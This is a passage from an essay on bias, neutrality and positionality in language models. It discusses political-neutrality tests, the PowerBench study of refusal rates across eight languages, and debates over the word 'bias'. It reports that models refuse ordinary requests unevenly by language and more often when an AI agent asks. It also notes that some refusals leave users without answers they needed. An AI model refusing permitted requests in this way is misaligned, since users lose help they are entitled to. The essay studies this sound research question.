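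No model is perfectly neutral, but some are closer than others, so developers needn't give up on reducing bias. If a model writes three paragraphs for one party and bullet points for the other, giving both parties three paragraphs would bring it closer to neutrality on almost anyone's view. The gap between Llama 4's 66% and Gemini's 97% seems to reflect a real difference in neutrality, even if no model could deserve 100% on every possible test.

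*From Bias to Positionality* objects to the goal of moving models closer to neutrality because it denies that a neutral point exists. It also warns that people already give models more credibility than they deserve, and that claiming neutrality makes this worse. Readers who know that a newspaper is conservative can allow for its slant, but they have no reason to do the same with a chatbot they think has no position.

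The comparison with a ruler also fails when a test measures several things. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than Grok 4, but it also refused more often. Ranking the two on neutrality therefore requires a judgement about whether a refusal is worse than an unqualified argument. Someone also has to decide which views to balance. OpenAI asks for balance among "legitimate" viewpoints, and Anthropic asks for it where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Deciding which viewpoints are legitimate, or whether consensus exists, raises the engineering view's problem of "unwanted by whom" again.

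So approximation makes sense for a specific fault, such as unequal effort, but much less sense for neutrality as a whole. The warning about credibility is a good reason for developers to publish their tests and principles, as both companies have done to some extent. It is a weaker reason to stop correcting unequal effort, because a user who gets a worse answer than her political opponent has reason to complain even if no perfectly neutral answer exists.

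### Biases that cancel out on average

Averages hid disparities between jobs in the pymetrics data, and they can also hide differences between models. In another part of *PowerBench*, Martorell and colleagues tested whether models refuse requests more often in some languages than in others. They translated 768 English requests into seven languages, including Spanish and Swahili. A quarter of the requests were controls, such as requests for dark fiction, that models tend to refuse even though they shift nobody's power. They excluded two of the 24 models from this comparison because those models' Swahili was unusable.

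Language made little difference to the models' average refusal rates, which varied by at most five percentage points across the eight languages within each type of request. Only two languages differed significantly from the overall average, both on requests to gain power at nobody's expense, which models refused more often in Swahili and less often in German.

Individual models had much clearer leanings. For each model, the researchers divided the odds of refusal in the language it refused most by the odds in the language it refused least. Some gap would appear by chance, so they repeated the calculation with the languages shuffled. The real ratios were 1.5 to 2 times as large as the shuffled ones. But the models hardly agreed on which languages they refused more often in, since the correlation between two models' rankings averaged between −0.01 and 0.13.

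Opposite leanings in two models can cancel out in an average. Suppose one model refuses 30% of requests in Hindi and 10% in French, and another refuses 10% in Hindi and 30% in French. The average refusal rate across the two models is 20% in both languages, but the first model still refuses requests in Hindi three times as often as requests in French.

The average also depends on whether models are weighted by use. When the researchers weighted each model by its share of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, requests to take power from others became more likely to be refused in Hindi and French than in English. This was largely due to one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounted for 40% of the weight. OpenRouter's traffic is a rough guide to what the public uses, but an average over 22 models can look balanced even when most people use a few models that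 aren't.

Language bias wasn't specific to requests about power, since it was about as large in the control requests. Some refusals may also reflect the model's poor command of a language, because a response that failed to engage with the request counted as a refusal. In both cases, users who needed an answer still didn't get one.

Martorell and colleagues don't think every bias they found is undesirable. When a request came from an AI agent instead of a person, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power-shifting request. They note that people could want models to be biased against letting AI agents gain power, though this might also encourage agents to pose as humans. A developer that agreed would be making a choice of values if it kept this tendency while removing the differences between languages.

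### Whether "bias" is the right word

*From Bias to Positionality* concludes that "bias" doesn't fully describe what language models do. It argues that the word works for a lending program because a law or a protected attribute provides the standard. When a model writes a story or discusses the meaning of life, there is no such standard and no decision to audit, so calling the model "biased" leaves unstated what it is biased relative to. In creative work, people often value a distinctive voice.

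The paper proposes asking about a model's *positionality* instead of whether it is biased. The term comes from feminist theories of knowledge and means the social and intellectual standpoint from which someone speaks. A model's position builds up in layers, from its training text through alignment training, standing instructions and the surrounding product to the conversation itself. At each layer, one can ask who the makers were, what they intended and what the system actually does.

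Describing alignment training as choosing a bias is an improvement when a dispute has no agreed standard. The paper borrows the example of websites that require real names. One can test whether such a site's program rejects unusual names more often, but the test doesn't settle what a real name is or whether the site needs the rule. Enforcing one answer means taking a position, which people can challenge directly.

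The claim that nothing supplies a standard for general language use seems too strong, though. Anthropic's pairs and the translated requests in *PowerBench* provide the kind of comparison that is supposedly missing. Objecting to a model that refuses a request in Hindi but grants it in French doesn't require a theory of where the model speaks from. The paper also anticipates the objection that a model is not a person with a life and can't answer for what it writes. It replies that people treat models as speakers anyway, so the idea helps explain the interaction. That is reasonable, but it means only the companies and people behind a model can answer for its position.

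*AI biases as asymmetries* appeared before *From Bias to Positionality*, but it can be used to defend the older word, "bias". Its symmetry definition counts a model's values as biases too, so calling a model biased doesn't imply that it ought to have no biases. The article also recommends that anyone who attributes a bias say which symmetry the system breaks and whether breaking it is desirable. This makes explicit what the bias is relative to, without new vocabulary. The defence is weak where neutral uses of "bias" usually are, because many people will hear the word as a complaint.

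Sometimes it is right to complain that a system is biased, not only to describe the position it reports from. Stinson argues that recognising that algorithms can be biased matters for deciding who is responsible for harm, which she separates from the question of where in a system the bias lies. One of her examples is Street Bump, an app that used smartphones in cars to detect bumps in the road and report where repairs were needed. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the app could send repair crews to the wrong places. It would be accurate to say that Street Bump reported from the position of wealthy drivers, but calling it biased adds that poorer neighbourhoods were losing repairs they should have had, and raises the question of whether its makers should have foreseen this.
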